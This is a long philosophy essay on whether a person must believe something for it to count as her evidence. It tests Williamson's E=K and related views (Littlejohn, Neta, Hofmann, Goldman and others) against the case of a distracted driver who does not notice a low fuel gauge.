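# Evidence without belief: what a state must be to count as evidence for a proposition

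## Evidence, belief and what it is to have evidence

Evidence is whatever supports a proposition. Fingerprints on a gun support the claim that a suspect held it, and smoke supports the claim that something is burning. Philosophers also use the word for what a particular person has to go on, and they disagree about whether she must believe a thing before it can serve as her evidence. The best-known version of the view that she must is Timothy Williamson's thesis E=K, that a subject's evidence is all and only what she knows. Others accept experiences and appearances that are not beliefs, or any state that carries information, as evidence.

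Suppose a driver on a motorway is thinking about a quarrel with her brother. The fuel gauge is in plain view, and its needle is just above empty. The gauge is part of her visual experience, but she forms no belief about it or about the fuel, and she drives past a filling station. Does she have evidence that the tank is nearly empty?

A belief is a state of taking a proposition to be true, which guides reasoning and action. Truth is also the standard for whether a belief is correct. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a false belief may bring benefits, such as more confidence in the kitchen, and still be defective as a belief. A person can believe something without thinking about it. Siegel and Silins, in *Consciousness, Attention, and Justification*, argue that a distracted driver believes that her car is running properly, since she would say so if asked and her handling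 of the controls makes sense if it is true. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, holds that believing something is more or less just a matter of facts about behaviour, potential behaviour and conscious experience.

We must therefore stipulate that nothing in the driver's conduct reflects the low needle, and that if a passenger asked how much petrol there was, she would have to turn her attention to the dashboard before she could answer. Otherwise the case would not test whether evidence requires belief, because a philosopher who thinks it does could reply that the driver believes, though inattentively, that the needle is low.

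Intuitions still conflict. Siegel and Silins describe a friend, Moe, whose moustache you have mocked for years. One day he asks whether he looks different, and you scan his face without noticing that the moustache has gone. When he tells you, you kick yourself. They take this to show that your experience of his bare lip gave you a reason to believe he had no moustache, a reason you didn't use. The driver will presumably kick herself too, ten miles later. But people also kick themselves for leaving a letter unopened, even though they don't have its contents as evidence. So the reaction may come from carelessness about getting evidence just as well as from carelessness about using it.

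An example of Hilary Kornblith's can be used to support the opposite conclusion. A conceited young physicist has just given a paper and is so obsessed with his own success that he never hears a senior colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith thinks the physicist's belief in his theory is now unjustified, and uses the case against the view that justification depends only on evidence. Feldman and Conee (1985) defend that view in *Evidentialism*. They reply that if the physicist is lost in thought and wholly unaware that anyone is objecting, neither his evidence nor his justification for believing his theory has changed. The driver is also lost in thought, but the needle does appear in her experience, whereas the objection apparently never enters his. Someone who holds that experience is what matters can therefore agree with Feldman and Conee about the physicist and with Siegel and Silins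 about Moe.

Simion (2024), in *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators*, holds that I can have evidence without attending to it. A table right in front of me is evidence for me that a table is there even if I pay it no attention. For Simion, whether a fact is evidence for me depends on whether it is easily available to my capacities for knowledge. Nobody can take in everything in the visual field, so a table near its edge may not count. By that standard, the verdict on the driver could depend on how low the dashboard sits.

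### Three readings of "evidence implies belief"

The phrase "evidence implies belief" runs together several claims, and the fuel gauge is a test of only one of them.

A person can have evidence for p without believing p. A juror who hears one credible witness place the accused at the scene and another, equally credible, place him in a different town has evidence for each story and may believe neither. Formal models of evidence routinely allow for this. *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (2013) represents a piece of evidence as a set of possible states of the world. Sources may be unreliable, and the sets an agent has gathered may have no state in common. The agent still forms beliefs from these sets, but if she believed whatever any one of them supported, she would believe contradictions.

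In the driver's case, the evidence, e, is that the needle rests just above empty, and the proposition it supports, p, is that the tank is nearly empty. The belief requirement is the disputed thesis that a subject has e as evidence only if the subject believes e. It does not require the subject to believe p. A driver who noticed the needle but, out of optimism, drew no conclusion about the fuel would satisfy it.

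The belief requirement also sets only a necessary condition, and there is good reason to think that believing e is not sufficient for having it as evidence. Beddor's *Prospects for Evidentialism* gives the example of Clarence, who believes for no good reason that he will be president one day. If believing a proposition made it part of his evidence, his evidence would include the proposition that he will be president, which trivially entails itself, and he would be justified in believing it merely because he believed it. The usual solution is to require justified belief or knowledge. Requiring knowledge keeps the belief requirement, on the standard assumption that knowing something involves believing it. The justified-belief view, as Beddor formulates it, does not clearly keep it. On that view, a person has e as evidence when she is justified in believing e, and people can be justified in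 believing things they do not actually believe, so the driver might meet this condition without noticing the needle.

A weaker claim is that only something capable of belief can have evidence. The belief requirement entails this claim, because anything with evidence would then have at least one belief, but the claim does not entail the belief requirement. The driver has thousands of beliefs, so one could accept the weaker claim and still count the needle's position as part of her evidence, even though she believes nothing about it. One could also deny that the gauge has any evidence, although it tracks the fuel much better than she does. Other capacities may matter as well. In Simion's example, a car in the driveway is no evidence for a three-year-old that its owner is home, because he cannot yet make the connection, though he presumably has many beliefs. The driver case does not settle whether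 a capacity for belief is necessary, and the question is pressing only for things whose capacity for belief is itself in doubt, such as language models.

### Four questions about evidence

Much of the argument about cases like the driver's conflates four separate questions: what kind of thing evidence is, what it is to have evidence, what it is for evidence to support a proposition, and what it is to base a belief on evidence.

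The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) contrasts the forensics expert, who can put evidence in a plastic bag, with Bertrand Russell, who thought of it as sense data, and W. V. Quine, who thought of it as the stimulation of sensory receptors. More recent candidates include known propositions and current mental states. In the car example, the evidence could be the needle, the fact that it rests just above empty, or the driver's visual experience of it. The choice affects whether having evidence requires believing it, since one can believe that the needle is low but not a needle or an experience. If the evidence is the experience, the driver may have it just by undergoing it.

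Evidence can exist without a person having it. In Beddor's example, the fact that a tree has 52 rings is excellent evidence that it is 52 years old, but Clara, who has never examined the tree or heard about it, does not have that evidence and gets no justification from it. Schroeder (2009), in *what does it take to 'have' a reason?*, makes a similar point with Max, whose smile is evidence that he is happy. If Max is a thousand miles away and you have no access to his face, his smile makes no difference to what it is rational for you to believe.

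Schroeder distinguishes two evidence relations. Objective evidence must be true, whether or not anyone grasps it. Subjective evidence must be within the subject's grasp, but it may be false. Schroeder thinks it is a mistake about the word "have" to treat a person's evidence as the part of the world's evidence that she possesses. When we say that Todd has a father, Larry, we mean that Larry is Todd's father, not that Larry is a father in his own right whom Todd possesses. Suppose a reflection on the glass makes a half-full gauge look nearly empty to an attentive driver. The needle is not near empty, so its being near empty cannot be objective evidence, yet she may have subjective evidence that she is low on fuel. For the inattentive driver with a working gauge, everyone can agree that the objective evidence exists. The dispute is over whether it is within her grasp, and what "grasp" would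 have to mean.

A defeater is a consideration that cancels or outweighs the support that a piece of evidence gives a proposition. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the two, as when a mechanic has told the driver that her gauge sticks near empty. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion, as when she remembers filling the tank twenty minutes ago. A defeater can itself be defeated, as when the mechanic calls to say that he was thinking of someone else's car. Justification therefore depends on a person's total evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. Since defeaters are also evidence, the belief requirement applies to them too. Its defenders must say that a warning light the driver hasn't noticed cannot defeat her confidence, just as a needle she hasn't noticed cannot support a doubt.

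A person has propositional justification for p when she has good enough reason to believe p, whether or not she believes it. She has doxastic justification when she believes p on the basis of good enough reason. Suppose Sherlock Holmes has strong evidence that the butler did it, but comes to believe it by reading tea leaves. Beddor describes him as having propositional justification without doxastic justification. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to base a belief on a reason. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, some think it takes a further belief about one's evidence, while others think it is enough that one's reasons cause the belief.

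The driver has no belief about the fuel, so she has no doxastically justified belief about it, but she may still have propositional justification for one. Someone might argue that she cannot base a belief on an experience she is not attending to, and so gets no reason from it. This argument needs the further premise that an experience gives you reason to believe something only if you can properly base a belief on it. Siegel and Silins call this premise Usability, and they doubt it. Their counterexample to the general idea, borrowed from James Pryor, is John, whose teachers taught him the wrong rules of statistical inference and who cannot think of better ones. His evidence still favours some attitude, if only suspending judgement, even though he cannot adopt that attitude for the right reasons.

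John's case is quite different from the driver's. She could look at the gauge in half a second, although a defender of Usability may say that her belief would then rest on a new, attentive experience rather than her earlier one.

### What evidence is for

The article on evidence in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests choosing between the many candidates for what counts as evidence by looking at the roles that evidence plays. Evidence justifies belief, guides a rational thinker, is a sign of the truth, and settles disputes.

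The justifying role is the centre of evidentialism. Feldman and Conee define this as the view that an attitude to a proposition is justified for a person at a time exactly when it fits the evidence the person has at that time. The attitudes are belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement. Someone looking at a green lawn in daylight should believe that there is something green in front of him. Our experience of the taste of sugar makes disbelief the fitting attitude to the claim that sugar is sour. On whether the number of ducks in the world is even, we should all suspend judgement. (The name covers other ideas too: *Varieties of Evidentialism* (2025) separates this account of justification from opposition to pragmatic reasons for belief and from the project of putting evidence first in epistemology.)

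Evidentialism is a theory of propositional justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* lists three questions the theory leaves open: what counts as evidence, what it takes to have evidence, and what it is for evidence to support a proposition. Evidentialists disagree widely about the second. Suppose that fifteen years ago you heard from a reliable source that a certain newscaster gets nearly everything wrong, and the memory is still stored but you cannot now retrieve it. If your evidence includes all your stored states, you are not justified in trusting him today. If it includes only what is before your mind, you may be, but it is then hard to explain how anyone is justified in the many beliefs they are not currently thinking about. An intermediate view counts whatever is easily available on reflection. The driver's experience fits none of these views neatly,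 because it is happening now but is hardly before her mind.

We can say that someone has evidence for a proposition without blaming her for not believing it. Feldman and Conee held that being justified in an attitude is the same as being epistemically obliged to take it, but McGrath, in *Evidentialism and Having Evidence*, defends evidentialism while giving up that claim. Simion takes the stricter view that a mind malfunctions if it fails to form a belief when sufficient evidence for it is easily available, much as lungs malfunction if they fail to take up oxygen.

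The role of evidence in guiding belief gives some reason to think that evidence is internal to the subject. Imagine two equally careful people with exactly the same experiences, one in an ordinary world and the other deceived by a demon. Many philosophers judge them equally rational. If rationality consists in responding well to evidence, it seems they must have the same evidence, and all they share is how things seem to them. Facts about needles and tanks would then not be part of anyone's evidence, even in the ordinary world. Williamson rejects this conclusion and the assumption that the two have the same evidence.

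Evidence's role as a sign of truth favours counting things outside the mind as evidence. Koplik spots, for example, were a sign of measles before any physician had made the connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this indicator evidence and contrasts it with normative evidence, which makes a belief more reasonable. Someone who sees the spots but has never had a chance to learn what they mean would be unreasonable to become more confident that measles is present. *The Evidence in Perception* draws much the same distinction between reliable and justifying evidence, and describes a natural way to connect them, on which justification requires the subject to possess something that makes the proposition probable. The observer of the spots falls short because they have registered the sign but lack the background knowledge to interpret it, whereas the driver knows what a low needle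 means but has not registered the needle.

Settling disputes requires something public. Two people who disagree about the fuel level can both look at the gauge, but neither can inspect the other's visual experience.

Perhaps no single thing can fill all these roles. The demon's victim and her luckier twin have the same experiences, so experiences are suited to guide both in the same way. But in the victim's world experiences are very unreliable signs of the truth, and in any world they are private. Physical facts make good signs and good arbiters, even when nobody is aware of them. In the car, the needle is an excellent sign of how much fuel is in the tank, and a passenger could end an argument by pointing to it, but it is not guiding the driver. Some of the disagreement over whether she "has evidence" may therefore be verbal, with one side thinking of signs and the other of guidance. But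 whether she has good enough reason, as she drives, to believe that she is about to run out of fuel is not a verbal question.

Philosophers who drop the belief requirement can adopt either of two accounts. On a quasi-justificatory account, a state is evidence if it supports belief as a premise would, though it is not a belief and is not itself justified. The driver's experience of the low needle could then be evidence she has but is not using. On a bare-information account, a state is evidence for p if it carries information about p, whether or not it bears on what anyone may reasonably believe. The needle's position is then evidence about the fuel even when no one is in the car. Both names are descriptive and do not come from a particular author, although Wright, in *Perceptual Justification* (2024), uses the similar term "quasi-inferential" for a model on which its looking to me as if P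 can, other things being equal, justify me in believing P.

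## The argument that evidence must be believed

The belief requirement is a by-product of E=K, Williamson's equation of evidence with knowledge. Hughes, in *Consistency and Evidence*, breaks the case for E=K into three premises: all evidence is propositional, all propositional evidence is knowledge, and all knowledge is evidence. To reach belief from there, one can leave out the claim that all knowledge is evidence and add a claim about knowledge that most epistemologists accept:

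1. All evidence consists of propositions.
2. A subject has a proposition as evidence only if she knows it.
3. A subject knows a proposition only if she believes it.
4. So whatever a subject has as evidence, she believes.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that the distracted driver has the needle's position as evidence must reject one of the premises. The only part of E=K that the argument uses is the claim that all evidence is knowledge, so it is unaffected by the objection that E=K counts too much as evidence, such as things we have learned through long chains of inference.

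### Why evidence would have to be propositional

A proposition is the kind of thing that people believe or know and that is true or false, such as that the knife is bloody. The knife itself is not a proposition. In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson starts from three roles of evidence. Evidence rules out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it, the best hypothesis explains it, and we condition on it to work out how probable a hypothesis is.

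Suppose a suspect says she was in Leeds at nine o'clock, and the police find a receipt from a London shop with her signature and the time on it. The proposition that she was in London at nine is inconsistent with her story, but a slip of paper isn't inconsistent with anything. If the police look for the best explanation, they will ask why she was in London, and "she was in London" is again something that can be true. The probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e is P(h & e)/P(e), and "h & e" makes no sense unless e can be true or false. Williamson doesn't object to courts calling the receipt evidence, but he thinks their reasoning relies on some proposition about the receipt.

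Neta (2008), in *What Evidence Do You Have?*, accepts the conclusion but rejects all three arguments for it. Williamson had pointed out that "Albania because ..." is ungrammatical, and that we can explain why Albania exists but not Albania itself. Neta replies that it is also grammatical to call a bloody knife evidence, and that if Williamson is willing to disregard grammar in that case, he can't rely on it for his own argument. Neta also argues that my sore throat may rule out the hypothesis that I feel fine, even if, strictly speaking, the hypothesis is inconsistent with a statement about my throat rather than with the throat itself.

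Neta's own argument is that only propositions could settle how confident a person should be. Suppose I am acquainted with a knife, a corpse, some blood, a kitchen, a living room and the defendant's fingerprints. In one version, the knife is bloody and has his prints on the handle, while in another the knife is clean and the prints are on the kitchen walls. I am acquainted with the same objects in both, but I should be much more confident of his guilt in the first. States, such as the knife's being bloody, don't settle the matter either. That state may be the same as the knife's being covered in a fluid with a certain chemical composition, and I may have no reason to think so. Neta admits that this is a "what else could it be?" argument, and that it allows a body of evidence to include some things that aren't propositions.

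Logins (2013), in *On Williamson's Account of Propositional Evidence*, rejects the premise itself. He disputes the claim that we choose between hypotheses on the basis of our evidence, and he argues that treating evidence as the thing a hypothesis explains has counterintuitive results. Anyone who follows him needs another account of how a knife or an experience makes a hypothesis more or less probable, since the standard mathematics of probability applies only to things that can be true.

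Opponents of the belief requirement may not have to accept this consequence. Many philosophers think that experiences have propositional content. If they're right, evidence could consist entirely of propositions, and a person could have some of it by seeing rather than by believing. The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that a person must know a proposition to have it as evidence.

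### Why she would have to know it

Williamson argues that evidence must at least be true because we use it to rule out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it. If false propositions could be evidence, some true hypotheses would be inconsistent with the evidence, and the inconsistency would be no reason to discard them. Bird (2018), in *Evidence and Inference*, finds the same rule in the law. Thomas Starkie wrote in 1834 that a hypothesis cannot be true if it conflicts with a single established fact, however well it fits all the others. Bird distinguishes this rule from the ban on believing contradictions, because that ban lets us drop either of two conflicting propositions, whereas the rule about evidence requires us to drop the hypothesis.

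True evidence can mislead. Williamson points out that when someone skilfully frames an innocent woman, true propositions about fingerprints and testimony make her guilt highly probable.

A proposition must be more than true to be someone's evidence, because nobody has an undiscovered truth as evidence. The subject needs some kind of access to that truth, and Williamson takes the obvious kind to be knowledge. In *Knowledge First* (2014), he writes that we are in no position to use facts we don't know as evidence. By itself this is an assertion, and much of its support comes from the failure of weaker conditions.

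Neta's urn examples show why true belief, even when justified, is not enough for evidence. I know that 99 billiard balls have come out of the urn, but I haven't been watching. I believe for no reason that every one of them was black, and by luck I am right. If true belief were enough, I would now have excellent evidence that the next ball will be black, and I plainly don't. Adding justification creates a different problem. Suppose I watched and saw 99 black balls, so I am justified in believing that the 100th will be black. If that belief is true and counts as evidence, I have 100 black balls to support a prediction about the 101st, then 101 to support a prediction about the 102nd, and so on for as long as the balls are black. A defender of E=K who thinks we can know things by induction needs to say that at some point in this series my beliefs stop being knowledge, even though they are still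 justified and true.

Every condition that fails here includes belief, so the failures show that belief isn't sufficient for having evidence, which the last section already gave reason to accept. They leave open whether belief is necessary or whether something else might take its place.

Bird has a more direct argument. He defines evidence by its use, so that p is in S's evidence if and only if S can gain knowledge by inference from p. (He assumes that the inference is faultless, that it relies on p, and that S has no other thoughts bearing on the conclusion.) If people could gain knowledge by inference from something other than evidence, which Bird calls "schmevidence", it would be hard to see why anyone should care about evidence. He then argues that an inference yields knowledge only if the reasoner knows the premises. Neither a false premise nor an unjustified one can yield knowledge,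 and Bird thinks the best explanation of both facts is that premises must be known. So all evidence is knowledge. Since we can also extend our knowledge by inference from anything we know, all knowledge is evidence. Bird therefore reaches E=K by a different argument from Williamson's.

Federico Luzzi has a counterexample to the claim that the premises must be known. Ingrid hears the television, concludes that her housemate, Humphrey, is in the lounge, and infers from this that he is in the house. Humphrey had switched the television on and left the room to fool her, but he has forgotten his trick and wandered back in for a few seconds. So Ingrid is right about the lounge only by luck. But she could not easily have been wrong about the house, because Humphrey is agoraphobic, though she doesn't know this, and would hardly ever leave the house without her noticing. Luzzi says she knows he is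 in the house without knowing the premise from which she inferred it.

Bird is not convinced, because he thinks it is too easy to hold a belief that couldn't easily have been wrong. He imagines an early Newtonian who believes that either force equals mass times acceleration or the Earth is over ten thousand years old. The Newtonian believes this only because he accepts the first part, which relativity shows to be strictly false. Given how old the Earth is, his belief couldn't easily have been wrong, but it isn't knowledge. Luzzi's case is much more worrying for E=K than for the belief requirement, because Ingrid does believe that Humphrey is in the lounge. Even if she can have a premise as evidence without knowing it, she still seems to need to believe it in order to reason from it.

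The word "can" leaves a bigger gap. The driver can't infer anything from the needle's position while she has no belief about it. But she could glance down, learn where the needle is and infer that she needs petrol, and she would then know her premise when she made the inference, as Bird's principle requires. If "can gain knowledge by inference from p" covers cases in which the subject must first find out that p, the definition allows facts she doesn't yet know to be evidence. If it excludes those cases, it assumes the disputed claim that the subject must already know or believe her evidence.

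### Facts within easy reach

A natural compromise is to count as evidence whatever a person is in a position to know, whether or not she knows it. Simion uses this condition in her account. It would keep evidence tied to knowledge without requiring belief, so the driver would have her evidence.

Williamson's argument against this compromise depends on a limit to how much a person can attend to at once. Suppose a guard has three monitors, each showing whether the alarm in one wing of a building has gone off. The screens will go dark in a couple of seconds, so she has time to read any one but not all three. Before she looks, each alarm has an independent probability of 0.1 of having gone off. Let q be the proposition that all three have gone off, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. In fact all three have gone off, and she reads the first monitor.

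On E=K, her evidence includes only that the first alarm has gone off, and the probability of q on her evidence is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. On the compromise, her evidence includes the state of each of the three alarms, since she was in a position to know each, and the probability of q is 1. It would be absurd for her to be certain that there are alarms in all three wings. She had no way of getting the whole body of evidence that makes q certain, even though she could have got any single part of it.

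A numerical example that Williamson uses for a different purpose can make the stakes look even higher. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random. If you learn that it is either 50 or an odd number below 50, the probability that it is odd is 25/26. The probability is the same if you learn instead that it is either 50 or an odd number above 50. But the two facts together imply that the number is 50, so the probability that it is odd is then 0. If you know only the first fact but could equally well have learned the second, you should be almost certain that the number is odd, unless the second also counts as part of your evidence, in which case you should be certain that it isn't.

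A defender of the compromise could require that the subject be in a position to know all her evidence together. The guard then has three candidate bodies of evidence, each containing the state of one alarm, and q has a probability of 0.01 on any of them. But other probabilities differ between them, such as the probability that the second alarm has gone off, which is 1 if her evidence comes from the second monitor and 0.1 if it doesn't. On E=K, her evidence comes from the first monitor because that is the one she read. A defender of the compromise needs some other way to choose, and it is hard to think of one that doesn't amount to asking what she actually took in.

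However, the argument shows that a person's evidence can't include everything she could have learned at a given moment, but doesn't rule out that it includes a single, conspicuous fact in front of her. A critic could therefore accept Williamson's verdict on the guard while disputing his verdict on the driver.

### Being guided by a fact

Littlejohn (2017), in *How and Why Knowledge is First*, defends the belief requirement. He says E=K has the surprising consequence that you cannot possess something as evidence unless you believe it, and he thinks this is correct. His argument is about what it takes for a fact to be someone's reason for believing, feeling or doing something.

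Littlejohn begins by arguing that reasons are facts, not states of mind. Agnes thinks that her upstairs neighbours have signed for a delivery of her wine and are keeping it. She is upset about what they have done, not about her own belief. The same thing can be her reason for being upset, for thinking she should complain and for going upstairs, so none of these reasons is a mental state. Donald Davidson held that only a belief could be a reason for another belief, because reasons must stand in logical relations to what they support. Littlejohn uses this requirement against him. He argues that a belief or an experience, considered as a state or event in someone's head, doesn't entail anything, and that only what the person believes can.

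If reasons are facts, a subject can have one only if she can be guided by a fact, and Littlejohn sets three conditions on this. First, she must be able to respond to the fact, and not just by luck. Suppose scientists put Agnes into a machine that feeds her illusions, and she smiles because it seems to her that her brother is graduating. By coincidence, he really is graduating at that moment. Her belief is true, but his graduating isn't her reason for smiling, because she has no contact with it. Second, the subject must have the authority to treat the fact as a reason, which she lacks if her belief is irrational. Third, she must use concepts, because grasping a fact requires grasping that a particular thing belongs to a general class.

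Knowledge satisfies all three conditions, but Littlejohn argues that perception alone does not. In his example, a thief breaks into a flat and grabs a stone from a spilled bucket marked "diamonds". By luck she picks the only real diamond among fakes that look just like it. She sees the diamond clearly and accurately, but Littlejohn thinks that she neither knows that it is a diamond nor does anything for the reason that it is one. He also draws on Charles Travis's argument that we see only particular things, such as a stone, a barn or the sun. The fact that a stone is a diamond doesn't reflect light into our eyes, so seeing the stone is not enough to make that fact available to us.

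John McDowell and others reply that we use concepts in experience itself, so experience can present a thing as a diamond before anyone judges that it is one. Littlejohn thinks this adds an unnecessary step. If what we see is not itself a proposition, some process must turn it into propositional content, and that process could just as well produce a belief directly. A creature that formed beliefs this way would have all our perceptual knowledge without experiences that supply it with reasons.

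On Littlejohn's view, I have no evidence about the barn in front of me until I know something about it, so evidence can't be what justifies my belief that it is a barn. Littlejohn accepts this consequence, though most epistemologists disagree, and he calls the idea that beliefs need good reasons "an extremely common mistake". His view also conflicts with the usual account of propositional justification, on which someone can have good enough evidence for a proposition that she doesn't believe and, in many cases, has never considered.

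The argument is strongest on what it takes to act or believe *for* a reason. Nobody claims that the driver is doing anything for the reason that her needle is low. Those who think she has evidence say that she has a reason and isn't using it. To answer them, Littlejohn must also claim that a person has a reason only if she could be guided by it without first changing her mind about whether it is true. He builds this claim into his account, and it closely resembles a premise that Siegel and Silins call Usability, which they doubt. Someone who shares their doubt can accept nearly everything Littlejohn says about Agnes and still think that the driver has evidence.

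### Perceiving without believing

We often see things without forming any belief about them, as when we see a bare lip without noticing it. Philosophers call this non-epistemic perception. Hofmann (2018), in *E=K and nonepistemic perception*, argues that perceiving a piece of evidence in this way can be enough for having it. He rejects the premise that having evidence requires knowing, but keeps the standard view that knowing requires believing. This gives him an answer where Littlejohn has none. If I can have evidence just by seeing the barn, then my belief that there is a barn can rest on evidence without resting on another belief. Hofmann offers his view as a framework for a new kind of foundationalism.

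The guard with the monitors is a problem for Hofmann too. Suppose all three screens are side by side, so that she sees them all at once but, because her attention is limited, takes in only one. If seeing is enough, her evidence includes all three alarms and she ought to be certain of q. Hofmann says only that non-epistemic perception *can* be sufficient, so he could reply that it isn't sufficient here, but then he would have to explain what makes the difference. He also has to explain how seeing a needle puts someone in possession of the proposition that it is near empty, rather than the many other true propositions about it. His view is compatible with experience having or lacking conceptual content. If experience lacks it, the step from the needle to the proposition needs more explanation.

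Alvin Goldman avoids that problem by starting with propositions. He proposes that a person's evidence consists of the propositions she has non-inferential justification to believe, whether or not she believes them. If the driver's experience of the dashboard gives her such justification to believe that the needle is low, that proposition is part of her evidence. Like Hofmann, Goldman rejects the premise that a subject must know her evidence, but he also drops the requirement that evidence be true, because people can be justified in believing falsehoods. If I see a convincing hologram of a vase on a table, my evidence could include the false proposition that there is a vase on the table.

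False evidence can no longer rule out hypotheses in the way that Starkie described. It also creates a technical problem, because falsehoods can be inconsistent with each other, while truths, as Williamson points out, are always consistent. If a stick in water looks bent and feels straight, and each sense gives me justification, my evidence might include both that it is bent and that it is not. The probability of a hypothesis on that evidence would be undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. One can repair the proposal by admitting only true propositions, or by saying that the two senses cancel each other's justification.

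That still leaves the restriction to what one is justified in believing without inference. Bird objects to restrictions of this kind because we forget most of what we perceive but remember what we inferred from it. Suppose someone infers q from something she saw, forgets what she saw, and later infers r from q. On a view like Goldman's, she seems to have no evidence for r, although she knows q and q supports r. The restriction would also exclude what doctors usually mean by evidence, the results of trials and of statistical analyses that pool many trials, because no one can get those results by observation alone.

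Thomas Kelly's objection to E=K brings out an attraction of Goldman's willingness to allow false evidence. A demon gives someone a perfect visual experience of blood on a knife, and she believes that there is blood on it. She doesn't know that there is, because there isn't. She could have known that there *appears* to be blood on the knife, but people who suspect nothing don't usually form beliefs about appearances. Williamson concedes that she therefore doesn't know this either, since knowledge requires belief. So on E=K she has no evidence that there is blood on the knife, yet her belief is surely better than a wild guess.

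Williamson replies that the belief is better than a guess because the believer formed it through the same good habits of mind that give people knowledge in ordinary circumstances, even though those habits fail in hers. This reply is coherent, but it means that a belief can be reasonable, in one sense of the word, while nothing in the believer's evidence favours it. That is a large concession for a theory of evidence, particularly if one thought that evidence is what makes beliefs reasonable.

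### Neta on accounts with and without belief

Neta divides accounts of evidence into doxastic ones, which require evidence to be believed, and non-doxastic ones, which don't. He tests both by asking whether they explain why we can use particular pieces of evidence to adjust our opinions, and why our confidence in any hypothesis should be proportional to the support our total evidence gives it.

He finds counterexamples to eight doxastic accounts. The urn is a counterexample to the accounts that appeal to belief, true belief, justified belief and justified true belief. Requiring reliability doesn't help either. Suppose a woman occasionally finds herself believing that she is in a certain complicated neurological state, and is always right. If she has no idea that the belief is reliable and finds it baffling, she shouldn't base any conclusions on it. Alvin Plantinga's example of a climber shows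 that coherence isn't enough. A burst of radiation has left the climber's beliefs unable to change, so he still believes that he is on a mountain ledge when he is sitting in an opera house. His beliefs are as coherent as they were on the ledge, but they are no longer evidence of where he is.

Neta argues against E=K by describing two people who each have a mental image of a speckled hen. One image has four speckles and the other has five. The speckles are well spaced and easy to survey, but neither person has counted them. Each believes that the number is more than three and less than seven. Neta says that the first person ought to be very confident that her hen has four speckles, and the second that hers has five. But they seem to know the same things. If each knows only that the number is four, five or six, and the three are equally likely, each should give a probability of one third to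 her hen having four speckles. So the difference in what they ought to think would have to come from something they don't believe.

Neta considers the reply that the two do know different things. Perhaps each knows, of every speckle in her image, that *that* one is *there*, so one knows four such truths and the other knows five. But someone with four speckles might pick out the same speckle twice, once by looking left from the third and once by looking up from the first. She would then know five such truths, though she should still think there are four speckles.

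Williamson's discussion of how people gather evidence suggests a better reply. He imagines an employer who reads the CVs of candidates from his favoured group much more carefully than the others. The employer's choice may fit everything he knows, but he is at fault for not being open enough to acquiring knowledge, which Williamson says is sometimes as easy as reading the page in front of you. The person imagining the hen could likewise be at fault for not counting, and the driver for not looking down, even if both respond perfectly to the evidence they have. On this view, she should count the speckles before becoming confident that there are four. Neta thinks that she should be confident already. He says that being distracted doesn't make her unable to count, just as a distracted motorist who runs a red light was still able to stop. But her ability to count may mean only that she can get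 the evidence, not that she already has it. The hen example seems to persuade mainly those who already think that an experience supplies evidence before anyone notices what is in it.

Dropping the belief requirement doesn't solve the problem by itself. If any attitude to a proposition were enough, then wanting John Kerry to win an election would give someone evidence that he had won, and a mathematician who supposed her theorem false in order to prove it would have evidence against it. Restricting the attitudes to those that tend to produce conviction would again let groundless beliefs provide evidence. Restricting them further, to those like seeming to see or seeming to remember, may exclude some obvious evidence. Neta's hypochondriac reads about a disease that makes people stop believing that they exist, and checks whether he has it. He has conclusive evidence that he doesn't, the fact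 that he believes he exists, but it isn't clear that he sees or remembers this fact.

Neta's alternative nearly restates the test. Your evidence consists of the propositions that, taken together, should determine your confidence in every hypothesis, provided you can use each of them to adjust your opinions. He calls this the "larcenous idea of evidence", or LIE, and admits to preferring theft to honest toil. With this definition he rejects the premise that a subject must know her evidence and avoids the counterexamples, but we can't use it to settle a disputed case. To apply it to the driver, we would first have to know whether she ought to be less confident that she has enough petrol, which is what we wanted to use a theory of evidence to find out.

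### Knowing what one does not believe

The remaining premise, that knowing something involves believing it, has had defenders, but there are surprisingly few arguments for it. The standard case against it comes from Colin Radford. An unconfident examinee answers questions about English history, thinking he is only guessing. His answers are right because he once had lessons in it, which he has completely forgotten. It is natural to say that he knows the dates, since he reliably produces them and learned them in the ordinary way, but less natural to say that he believes them, since he would tell you he has no idea.

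One can dispute either that the examinee knows the dates or that he doesn't believe them. Williamson thinks the examinee may well know them, but notes that philosophers who expect knowledge to come with reasons the subject can recognise may deny it. One can also say that the examinee does believe the dates, because he stores them as true and they guide what he writes. On this view, he is mistaken in thinking that he is guessing.

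Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Knowing That P without Believing That P*, complain that most epistemologists treat the entailment from knowledge to belief as obvious and rarely argue for it. They describe five cases in which, they think, someone knows something without believing it, or at least without determinately believing it, and present empirical evidence that other people's intuitions about the cases are similar. The word "determinately" matters in the case of the examinee, who writes down the right year but wouldn't bet on it or use it to work out the date of anything else. If belief is a state that guides both reasoning and action, he has only part of it, so we may have no good reason to say flatly that he believes his answer or that he doesn't.

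David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer have replied that knowledge requires only dispositional belief, meaning that the information is stored and available even if the subject isn't currently endorsing it. Wesley Buckwalter, Rose and John Turri distinguish thin belief, which is little more than registering something as true, from a thicker kind that also involves some commitment to it, and argue that knowledge requires only the thin kind. These replies make it easier to defend the claim that knowledge entails belief, but they also weaken the belief requirement. If knowledge requires only thin belief, a person's evidence can include a great deal that she would sincerely deny believing.

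E=K could still be true if knowledge did not entail belief. The examinee would have the dates as evidence because he knows them, and one would have to give up only the conclusion that evidence must be believed. The difficulty would be for the way Williamson connects knowledge and belief. In his 2014 essay he compares knowing to doing and believing to trying, so that we have a belief whenever our capacities for knowledge are at work, whether or not they succeed. If the examinee has the success without the attempt, the comparison fails for him, although people do plenty of things, such as blinking, without trying to. Littlejohn would also have a problem, because the examinee regards his answers as guesses, and it is hard to see what authority he has to reason from them.

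None of this would give the driver any evidence. The examinee once learned the dates and still has them stored, but the driver has never registered where the needle is. She doesn't know that it is low, even on the least demanding view of knowledge. A philosopher who counts the needle's position as part of her evidence must therefore say that a person can have evidence she does not know.

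## Experiences and appearances as evidence

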